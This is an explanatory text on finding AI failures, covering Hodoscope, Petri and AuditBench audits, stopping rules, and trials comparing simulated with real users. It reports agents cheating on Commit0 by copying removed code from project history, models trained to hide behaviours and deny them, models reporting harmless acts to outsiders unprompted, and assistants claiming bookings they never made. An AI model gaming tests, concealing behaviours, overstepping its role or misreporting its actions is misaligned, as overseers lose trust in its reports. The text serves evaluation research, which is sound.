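A company without OpenAI's resources can use a fixed list of signs. *TRACE* (2026), a system for improving agents, counts a thumbs-down, a failed tool call or an abandoned session as explicit evidence of dissatisfaction. It also looks for implicit signs, such as a user who repeats a question in different words or suddenly changes the subject. Each sign $s$ has a weight $w_s$, and the score for the session is

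$$c = \max_s \; w_s \cdot \text{conf}_s$$

where $\text{conf}_s$ is the system's confidence that the sign is present. The system investigates any session with an explicit sign or a score of at least 0.7. Implicit signs have a weight of 0.8 or 0.5, so the weaker ones can never reach 0.7 by themselves. Nor can they do so together, because the formula takes the largest product and doesn't add them up. A customer who shows five faint signs of giving up will therefore go unnoticed.

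All these methods miss failures that leave the user happy. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) defines invisible failures as cases where the answer was wrong or inadequate but the user didn't object and may have thanked the assistant, and classes them as the most dangerous kind. A customer wrongly told that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin has no reason to complain until bleeding starts, and by then is unlikely to return to the chat. Sycophancy is also hard to find with these methods, since flattered users seldom complain.

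Some failures are found by luck. OpenAI's method caught a possible romance scam, in which ChatGPT had helped a user write a message begging someone for a gift card. The model flagged the message because it was full of the user's own distress, and might have missed a calmer one.

### Comparing how models behave on the same tasks

A cheat or strange habit is often more common in one model than in others. Hodoscope, a tool by Zhong and colleagues, uses this difference to search records of agents at work. It needs at least two groups of records to compare, such as records of several models doing the same tasks, or of one model doing two versions of the tasks.

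The tool splits each record into single actions, such as a command or an edit to a file. A model summarises each action in two short lines that say what the agent did and why, leaving out details such as file names. Without this step, actions tend to group by the software project instead of by what the agent was trying to do. The tool then embeds the summaries and places them as points on a flat map, with similar actions close together. For each group $g$, it estimates how densely that group's actions cover every point $p$ on the map, and calculates

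$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} \hat f_{g'}(p)$$

where $\hat f_g(p)$ is the density of group $g$ at that point and $K$ is the number of groups. The second term is the average density of the other groups. If one of three models has a density of 6 at some point and the other two have 1 and 2, the difference is 4.5, and the map turns red there. A reviewer clicks on points in the red areas and reads the original actions. The tool can also produce a reading list, which favours actions that are distinctive and far from those already on the list.

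Zhong and colleagues used it to find an unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code that the benchmark's makers have removed from a software project. The makers had left the project's history in place, so an agent could look up the missing code and copy it. The map for the model MiniMax-M2.5 had a red area full of commands that searched this history. After Zhong and colleagues reported the flaw, the maintainers removed the history and ran the tests again. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and it took almost four times as long to finish.

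Four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each. The scores are all multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests the test had only 16 tasks. If so, each of the four lost two tasks, and chance differences between runs could explain some of that. MiniMax-M2.5's five-task drop is more convincing, especially given the commands and the longer running time.

Zhong and colleagues measured how much reading Hodoscope saves by counting the actions a reviewer would have to read to reach the first clear case of cheating. They compared Hodoscope's reading list with a random order on Commit0, SWE-bench, and ImpossibleBench, which contains tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating.

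| Test | Share of actions that were clear cheating | Actions read with Hodoscope | Actions read in random order | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 6 | 6 times |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 29 | 10 times |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 91 | 23 times |

The saving is largest where cheating is rare, which is also where a reviewer needs it most. On Commit0 the saving is five actions, so anyone who had read a few dozen of MiniMax-M2.5's commands at random would probably have found the flaw too. The counts also hold only if the reviewer reads just the group that cheated. On Commit0, a reviewer who didn't know which of the 15 models to suspect would have to start on every model's list, though that is still very little reading compared with 18,503 actions.

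Processing 11,855 actions from SWE-bench cost about $35. Using weaker models from 2024 to summarise and embed the actions made little difference to the results, so a search could cost considerably less.

The method is poor at finding failures that all the groups share. If every model had copied from the project's history equally often, the differences between them would have been close to zero. If the pharmacy compared the old and new versions of its assistant this way, it could discover that the new version had started inventing bookings, but it would probably miss opening hours that both versions got wrong. A failure that occurs in only one run may also leave no visible cluster. Many differences are harmless, such as two models using different ways to find a bug, so someone has to read the actions and decide which differences are failures.

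### Automated auditors

The methods so far search records of past events, while an automated auditor creates new situations. Anthropic released one, called Petri, in October 2025. Researchers give it seed instructions, each a short description in ordinary language of something they want to explore. An auditor model turns each seed into a scenario, plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools the target model calls. It adapts to the target's replies over many turns and can roll the conversation back to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcripts for traits such as deception and sycophancy, so researchers can start with the worst. According to Anthropic, testing a new hypothesis takes only minutes of hands-on effort.

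In a pilot with 14 models and 111 seeds, several models placed in fictional companies tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Anthropic had seen this earlier in its Claude 4 models. The pilot added the finding that models sometimes tried to report plainly harmless acts, such as a company dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. People listing risks in advance would be unlikely to think of this failure.

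The auditor can improvise, which makes such finds possible, but it still starts from seeds that people wrote. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. Its developers recommend brainstorming widely, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. They then try rough versions on a few models, read the transcripts and rewrite the seeds that don't work. With two auditor models, the larger set produces 362 transcripts for each model tested, which is a lot to read closely.

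*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such searches find failures known to be there. The researchers trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, and to deny it when asked. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

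With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. When it could also read transcripts that the first version of Petri produced from its default seeds, its success rate fell to 30.9%. With the transcripts, it found deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found an unusual concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues attributed Petri's limited help to the default seeds, which mostly involved high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings of texts for the target to complete, and returned them all to the investigator.

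The exact rates will not carry over to current tools. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, Petri has changed a lot since, and a behaviour that researchers plant and train a model to deny may be harder or easier to find than one that arises by accident. But the results were uneven because the auditor searched mostly where its seeds directed it, and this will be true of any auditor.

The auditor may also be unwilling to look for some failures. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that existing auditors either refuse to play malicious users or fail to draw out harmful work, which makes the target look safer than it is. Changes to the scenarios can also make a target look safer. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more natural, several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. Staff who read the transcripts concluded that some of the models had missed the planted opportunities, which now came later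 and among more ordinary material.

Petri's third version, which Anthropic announced in May 2026, works with another tool, Bloom, that examines a chosen behaviour in more depth. Anthropic also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. An add-on called Dish lets the auditor test a model inside the real product's software, using what Meridian Labs describes as the product's own system prompt and tools. For the pharmacy, this would mean auditing the assistant that customers use, including its access to the order system.

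### Experts and people whom a failure could hurt

In open-ended testing, experts use the assistant without a script. They bring their own tasks and write down what they wanted, what they got and why it was wrong. A pharmacist, for example, will notice a dose that is right for adults but wrong for a child of a given weight, which a customer or a general-purpose model would probably miss. Expert testing partly makes up for the weakness of reviewing customers' reactions, because an expert can recognise a bad answer that a customer would be grateful for.

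Users' written notes are important for understanding failures. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a system for evaluating assistants with the people who use them, found failures in 45 of 194 conversations (23%). Most could be understood only by reading the transcript together with the user's note about the outcome. One user reported that a model sometimes invented the wrong source when given a link. In 11 of the 45 failures, the user was clearly dissatisfied, but neither the transcript nor the note was enough to establish the cause. A follow-up question on the same day might have established it in some of these cases.

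People from affected groups know about different failures. A carer who orders for three relatives may find that the assistant mixes up their prescriptions, and a Welsh speaker may find that its warnings get vaguer in Welsh. Some people worth inviting would never use the assistant. Li and colleagues found that most recorded incidents with generative AI hurt people outside the conversation, and none of the methods based on users' reactions will include them. A woman with a controlling former husband could probably think of several ways he could get her medication history out of the assistant, and would know which details he already had.

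This kind of testing is slow and covers few cases. If each conversation took 20 minutes, 194 of them would take about 65 hours, not counting time to read the notes. Ten hospital pharmacists may all look for the same drug interactions and never ask about other topics, such as parking. A company that can run only a few sessions will probably learn more from people with different problems than from a larger group of similar experts.

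### Turning a find into a named category

Some of the apparent failures that a search finds will be accidents or artefacts of the test. The tester first repeats the conversation several times to see whether the failure recurs, and checks that the test software didn't cause it. For example, if the pharmacy's assistant says that it has booked a call, someone must check that it has no booking tool.

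The next step is to change one thing at a time. Anthropic's researchers did this with the models that reported wrongdoing. They reran the scenarios with less freedom for the model to act, without the company's leaders being involved, or without real wrongdoing, and the models reported less often in each case. At the pharmacy, a tester could remove the question about medicines or the customer's request for a call. If the assistant still invents bookings without the question about medicines, the failure has little to do with warfarin. In Commit0, the decisive check was to remove the project's history and see whether the scores fell.

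Somebody also has to decide whether the behaviour is wrong and who is at fault. Sheahan counts the gift-card message as likely misuse by the user, not misbehaviour by ChatGPT, so it falls under a different policy and perhaps goes to a different team.

The failure then needs a name at a useful level of generality. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) has a model sort failures by rules that would also suit human testers. The model should group failures that happen for the same reason, even if their topic and wording differ, and create a new category only when no existing one fits. Under these rules, an invented booking, stock reservation or message to the local branch belongs in the category "claims to have done something it has not done". ChatGPT's promises of background work come close to this category.

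Models can propose categories of failure, but people should check them. *LOGOS* (2025) describes a system that builds categories from texts automatically, and compares the system's categories with a list of known failures in teams of AI agents. Two known failures, conversation resets and withheld information, had no matching category. Eight categories matched nothing on the list, including one for overconfident but incorrect statements. Some of these eight may be real discoveries, and some may be too vague to use.

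Once the failure has a name and a definition, the tester can write a grader for it. For the pharmacy, an answer fails if it states or implies that the assistant has carried out an action that the system's log doesn't record. It passes if the assistant says it can't carry out the action and explains how the customer can. People then label a new set of answers, separate from those that inspired the rule, and compare their labels with the grader's to get a first estimate of its error rates.

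Adding examples of the new failure to the grader's instructions can make the grader less accurate. Zhong and colleagues gave graders six examples of cheating that they had found with Hodoscope. They measured the probability that a grader would rate a random cheating run as more suspicious than a random honest one. For GPT-4o-mini this rose from 0.62 to 0.68, but for the much stronger GPT-5.4-mini it fell from 0.97 to 0.93. At a setting where GPT-5.4-mini wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, it caught 86% of the cheating without the examples and 58% with them. The examples may have made it focus on those particular cheats and miss others. Testers should therefore try the grader with and without examples before relying on it.

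Once the grader works, testers can run it on old transcripts to see how long the failure has existed. They can also expand the regular stress tests with prompts that might provoke the failure. Testers need to define a failure before they can report its rate, as Williams and colleagues did for calculator hacking.

### When to stop searching

A search could go on forever, so testers need some way to judge whether it is still worth the money. A simple estimate comes from the number of failure types they have seen exactly once. If a search has produced $n$ confirmed failures, and $f_1$ types have turned up only once, the probability that the next confirmed failure will be of a new type is about

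$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate. Alan Turing developed the idea while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to software testing, borrowing from ecologists who use it to estimate how many species in a forest they have yet to find.

Suppose the pharmacy has 200 confirmed failures, and 12 of them are of types that appeared only once. About 6% of further failures (12 ÷ 200) should then be of a new type. If the 200 failures are put in random order, the last one is of a new type only if no other failure shares its type. The chance of that is 12 in 200, and the next failure found should have about the same chance of being new.

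The 6% is a share of failures, not of conversations. If testers have to read 50 transcripts to confirm one failure, they should expect to find a new type about once every 830 transcripts (50 ÷ 0.06). A company can decide in advance whether finding a new type justifies that much reading. If the pharmacy had chosen to stop searching when the estimate fell below 5%, it would continue for now.

In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) propose a similar rule for releasing software. The developer collects reports from trial users until the estimate falls below the risk the company will tolerate. The authors show that the estimate errs on the cautious side on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common faults and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true figure 7.7%. But a developer with a single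 sample from that simulation would have underestimated the risk 43% of the time.

The margin of error can be large. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that in the worst case the expected squared error is about 0.61 ÷ $n$. With 200 finds, this gives a typical error of about 5.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the pharmacy's estimate of 6%. Most mixtures of failures produce smaller errors than the worst case, but a company still shouldn't treat 4.9% as meaningfully different from 5.1%.

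The estimate also depends on how testers record failures. Bug databases usually merge duplicate reports, which erases how often each type of failure occurred. If the pharmacy kept one entry for each type, every type would appear once and the estimate would always be 100%. Splitting categories too finely also inflates the estimate. If testers recorded an invented booking for Tuesday and an invented booking for Wednesday as different types, they would create many rare types that don't exist. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) warns that such artificial types can make stopping rules unreliable. Categories that are too broad make the estimate too low, so a tester who files everything under "wrong answer" will soon conclude that there is nothing left to find.

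The formula doesn't account for severity, so it makes sense to count serious failures separately. If 20 of the 200 finds could injure someone, and six of those 20 are of types seen only once, the estimate for serious failures is 30%. The company would then have good reason to continue searching, even if the overall figure were very low.

The estimates also require the search to stay roughly the same while it runs. Böhme tested them on AFL, a program that tests other software with huge numbers of inputs and learns from those that do something new. Ten minutes into one run, AFL had reached 70.5% of the code, and the related formula for predicting progress predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes. AFL actually reached 83.3%, because it had found a way into a new part of the program. Red teamers and automated auditors learn in much the same way, so the estimate can be far too low just before one of them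 finds a new approach.

It helps to estimate, separately for each search method, the chance that the next failure will be of a new type. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) uses such estimates to decide which source to try next. If automated auditors have found 100 failures, including three types seen only once, and pharmacists have found 30, including nine such types, the estimates are 3% and 30%. The pharmacy should probably pay for more sessions with pharmacists, unless they cost over ten times as much per confirmed failure.

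None of these figures applies to failures that the search can't reach. The quantity that the formula estimates is

$$U = \sum_{i \,\text{unseen}} p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the next find *by this search* will be of type $i$. If the pharmacy's testers write only in English, a failure that occurs only in Welsh has a $p_i$ of zero. It adds nothing to the sum, however often it harms Welsh-speaking customers, and another 10,000 English conversations would leave it at zero. Böhme compares this to an ecologist's net, which can't catch species smaller than its mesh, and to a light trap, which won't attract insects that ignore light.

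For the same reason, an estimate from stress tests is not the chance that a customer will meet a new failure. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas can estimate that chance only when the reports come from a sample of real users and every encounter is counted. Testers can learn something about how far the two differ by searching in a very different way. If Welsh-speaking testers find three new types among their first ten failures, the pharmacy has been searching too narrowly and should look at what else its earlier testers had in common.

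## Testing with people and with simulated users

The pharmacy's stress test gives the assistant everything it needs in one message: the warfarin, the sore knee and the ibuprofen. A real customer may mention only the knee. Even if the assistant asks about other medicines and gives the right warning, the customer may misread it or take the tablets anyway. Testers can't find these problems with a fixed prompt. They have to watch people use the assistant, or have it talk to a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the part of a person.

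### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much difference real people make. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

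The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford, then recruited 1,298 adults living in the UK and randomly divided them into four groups. Three groups were each given a different model to consult (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group produced 600 responses.

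When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, which had no model, chose the right action about as often as the people using models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

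The answers got lost in two places.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model names one when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model mentions one while talking to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The person names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss came partly from people leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely, and in 16 the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. One recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, in very similar words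 and got opposite advice. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, one volunteer wrote of a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o said it might be a migraine and suggested rest in a dark, quiet room.

The second loss happened after the model had given a correct answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions at the end, and 38.7% of those were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so people were barely able to tell the correct suggestions from the incorrect ones.

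Neither of the usual inexpensive tests would have predicted this. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on these questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the corresponding scenario right. An exam question includes the relevant facts, and the model answers it directly, so the test skips both stages at which information was lost.

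Simulated patients have to describe their symptoms and draw their own conclusions, but they did both too well. In 300 simulated conversations, they named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They were also strangely uniform. Each model was tested on each scenario ten times, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients either all chose the right course of action or all chose a wrong one.

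The simulated results were little help even for predicting which scenarios people would struggle with. With GPT-4o, when simulated patients chose the right action 10 percentage points more often on one scenario than on another, real people did so only about 3 points more often. There was no visible relationship for naming conditions. With only ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise, and there could still be a moderate relationship.

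The trial was artificial too. Participants earned £2.25 each and had no headache. A person in real pain might describe it better than someone who has only read about it on a card, or might panic and describe it worse. So 34.5% is a poor estimate of how well patients at home would do. The comparison with the control group is more reliable, because that group faced the same artificial conditions.

### Trials with newer models

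Bean and colleagues collected their data in the autumn of 2024, and all three models are long out of date. A newer model might ask better questions and give one clear recommendation where GPT-4o offered a choice. Much of the later research can't show whether newer models do better in this way, because it tests models without people.

Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 written cases to 22 ChatGPT models, ten times each. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and newer models showed no overall improvement. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for medical questions, on 60 written cases and found that it underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the test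 forced the product to choose from four lettered options and stopped it from asking questions, which is not how people use a health chatbot. The objection is fair, and it also applies to tests with reassuring results. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), such studies usually start from a finished case description and end with a single urgency rating.

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) tests a triage assistant in conversation, with GPT-5.2 as the assistant, the simulated patient and the automated judge. Using one model for all three roles is convenient, but if the model underrates an important symptom, the patient may not mention it, the assistant may not ask about it, and the judge may not notice the omission.

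One study did involve real patients. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. That is encouraging, but the study took place at one hospital, had no comparison group, and was funded by Google's parent company. Even with no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could be as high as about 3%. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is a closer successor to the Oxford trial. It enrolled 6,360 people, compared the Chinese model DeepSeek with a search engine, and finished in July 2025.

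Bean and colleagues were unsure whether better models would narrow the gap between how a model performs alone and how it performs with a person. Higher exam scores could bring better results for users, or just make the gap look larger.

### Novices in a laboratory

People can also get less help from a model on dangerous tasks than its test scores suggest. Language models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, which raised the fear that they could teach beginners skills useful for causing an outbreak. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory.

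For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on tasks that stood in for the skills of concern. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them. The researchers had registered their main question in advance, so they couldn't later switch to one with a more favorable answer.

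Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, with so few successes in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

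They therefore ran a further, unplanned analysis that pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. On this evidence, a modest benefit is quite likely and a very large one is unlikely, at least for beginners using the models of that summer.

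Between the second week and the last, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while participants without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

Hong and colleagues caution that their result is not a worst-case estimate. Newer models, specialised tools and more practised users could change it. A company can't use a trial of mid-2025 models to clear one it releases at the end of 2026, and a trial takes months, so risk judgments about new models must rest mostly on quicker tests. Those tests may overstate what a beginner could achieve, but nobody knows by how much for a model that hasn't been through a trial.

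The loss of information that harms a patient can also protect the public from a clumsy attacker. This protection is uncomfortable to depend on, because an assistant that learns to ask for the facts its user forgot to mention will be safer for the pharmacy's customers but could also be more useful to someone with bad intentions.

### How simulated users work

Trials with people are slow, so most tests of long or complicated tasks use simulated users. The tester gives a language model written instructions for playing a user, including who the user is, what they want, what they know and when to stop. The pharmacy might describe a 70-year-old woman who takes warfarin, wants something for her knee, and won't mention the warfarin unless the assistant asks. The model writes an opening message, and software relays messages between the model and the assistant until the simulated customer ends the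 conversation. A grader then reads the transcript or, if the assistant can change orders, checks the order system.

The detail about not mentioning the warfarin largely determines what the test measures. Without it, the model playing the customer may well mention the warfarin in its first message, and the test would then add only small talk to the old fixed prompt. But the tester had to guess that real customers don't bring it up, and can confirm this only by observing real customers.

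Testers can check a simulator by having people do the same tasks with the same assistant. They can then compare how people and simulated users behave, how often the assistant succeeds with each, and how each group rates it afterwards.

### Comparing 31 simulators with people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares people with simulated users on tau-bench, which tests an agent that handles customer service for an airline and an online shop. The agent must follow company policy and make the right changes in a database. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of people each covered every task, which showed how much people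 differ from one another.

To compare behaviour, the researchers counted features of the customers' messages, such as politeness or signs of uncertainty. For each feature they calculated a Dice score, which is the smaller of the two values as a percentage of their average:

$$\text{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{\min(x, y)}{(x + y)/2}$$

Here $x$ is the simulator's value and $y$ is the human one. Identical values score 100. When GPT-4o played the customer, it expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, while people did so in 7.3%. Its Dice score for uncertainty is therefore

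$$100 \times \frac{7.3}{(14.6 + 7.3)/2} = 66.7$$

A simulator that was half as uncertain as people would also get 66.7, so the score measures the size of a mismatch but not its direction. GPT-4o scored much lower on short messages, at 6.7, because it wrote messages of three words or fewer 1.0% of the time, compared with 29.0% for people.

Zhou and colleagues averaged such scores within four groups: communication style, how customers give out information, how they ask for or express clarity, and how they react when something goes wrong. Because the scores compare averages across all conversations, a simulator could score well by making every customer moderately polite, even if half of real customers are very polite and half are rude.

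The second measure concerns outcomes. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five bands by difficulty and calculated the *expected calibration error*,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of tasks in band $b$, $N$ is the total number of tasks, and the two values of $\hat p$ are the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers.

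The bands matter because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall success rate. Suppose 60% of tasks are easy, and the agent completes 90% of them with simulated customers and 80% with people. On the other 40%, it completes 30% with simulated customers and 40% with people. The overall success rates are 66% and 64%, only two points apart, but the calibration error is 0.10 because the simulation is off by ten points in each band.

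The third measure compares ratings. People and models filled in the same survey about the agent, for instance on how efficient and how human-like it was. Eval is 100 minus the average difference between their answers, as a percentage of the scale. The *User-Sim Index* is the average of all six parts:

$$\text{USI} = \frac{1}{6}\bigl(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + (1 - \text{ECE}) \times 100 + \text{Eval}\bigr)$$

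where $D_1$ to $D_4$ are the four behaviour scores. The best simulator, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when Zhou and colleagues compared the human groups with one another, so that is a more sensible target than 100.

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 |
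| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 |
| Outcomes, (1 − ECE) × 100 | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 |

Communication style accounts for about seven of the 17 points that separate DeepSeek-V3.1 from people. Some of this gap may not matter to a tester. For example, one style feature is how often customers use a dash, and a simulated customer who uses too many is probably still good enough for a pharmacy's test. On outcomes, DeepSeek-V3.1 was within four points of the human score. A company should look at the parts of the score that are relevant to its own question, as Zhou and colleagues also recommend, and pay less attention to the total.

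Other differences in behaviour make the agent's job easier. Simulated customers tended to give their names, email addresses and order numbers at once, and to redirect the conversation politely, whereas people complained. When GPT-4o played the customer, nearly half of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%. It did worse with four models trained specially to imitate users than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, so a simulated customer who is harder to serve is not necessarily more realistic.

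The ratings were also too kind. GPT-5.1 found the agent far more human-like than people did, and was more willing to use it again.

People also disagreed with tau-bench's automatic check of the database, judging 70.6% of the officially failed conversations to be successes. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the check misses what customers care about, and it may sometimes be too strict. But customers can't see the database, and someone whose refund went to the wrong card may leave satisfied, so some of these cases are probably real failures that the customer didn't notice.

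The study may exaggerate the gap because of how Zhou and colleagues filtered the human conversations. They kept only those that passed a screen by GPT-5, which was told to check, among other things, whether the survey answers looked human or AI-generated. This screen keeps out participants who paste in a chatbot's answers, but it may also remove honest people who write in a polished way. When the researchers judged 51 of the conversations themselves, they found 40 good ones, six of which GPT-5 had rejected.

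### Which people a simulator resembles

A simulator may be a fair substitute for some customers and a bad one for others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave 18 of tau-bench's shopping tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. The agent was GPT-4o. In the United States, they recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age groups.

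| Group | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

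The calibration error here is in percentage points. The agent did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English, even after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The difference was largest among people over 55, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences in success between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

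Simulated users also predicted results less accurately for some groups, particularly speakers of African American Vernacular English and people in India. A company that tested only with simulated users would get a single success rate that hid an 11-point gap. The pharmacy faces the same problem with its Welsh-speaking customers. Telling a model to play a Welsh speaker may help, but it could also produce a caricature, and the pharmacy would need some real Welsh speakers to check.

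Tests with simulated customers underestimated the agent's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks it had never completed with simulated customers, and with 39.0% on tasks it had completed 60% of the time. Part of the underestimate is probably due to chance, since Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each. If the agent can complete a task a fifth of the time, it has a 33% chance of failing all five runs.

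The agent's success rate also depended on which model played the customer. Across all the shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that upgraded its simulated customers and its assistant in the same month could mistake the effect of the new simulator for an improvement in the assistant.

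Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who was at fault. With simulated customers, the agent alone caused 48.9% of the failures and the customer 40.0%. With people, the agent caused 24.5% and the customer 62.2%. Simulated tests could therefore lead engineers to fix the agent's database commands when its larger problem is that people misunderstand it or forget some of what they came for. Blaming the customer for those failures also somewhat understates the agent's responsibility, since a good shop assistant expects customers to be vague.

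Rewriting the simulator's instructions is only a partial remedy. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and get frustrated. It became less polite, which brought it closer to people, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, compared with 6% of people's. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with a narrower instruction to limit politeness, which reduced the error for some of the groups that the simulator had matched worst. Changing one behaviour at a time and checking each change against people looks more promising than asking a model to be realistic in every way at once. The final check should use different people from those whose conversations guided the changes.

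### Long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. An assistant might respond well when a user first mentions suicide and badly after hundreds of messages. A test that stops after one or even five answers can't detect this decline.

More failures in longer conversations do not by themselves show that safeguards weaken, because every extra message is another chance to fail. If an assistant fails on 0.1% of messages regardless of length, a conversation with five messages has about a 0.5% chance of containing a failure, and one with 200 messages has an 18% chance. To separate the two explanations, let $h_t$ be the probability that the assistant fails at message $t$ if it has not failed before. The chance of at least one failure in $T$ messages is

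$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - h_t)$$

The safeguards are weakening only if $h_t$ itself rises as the conversation goes on.

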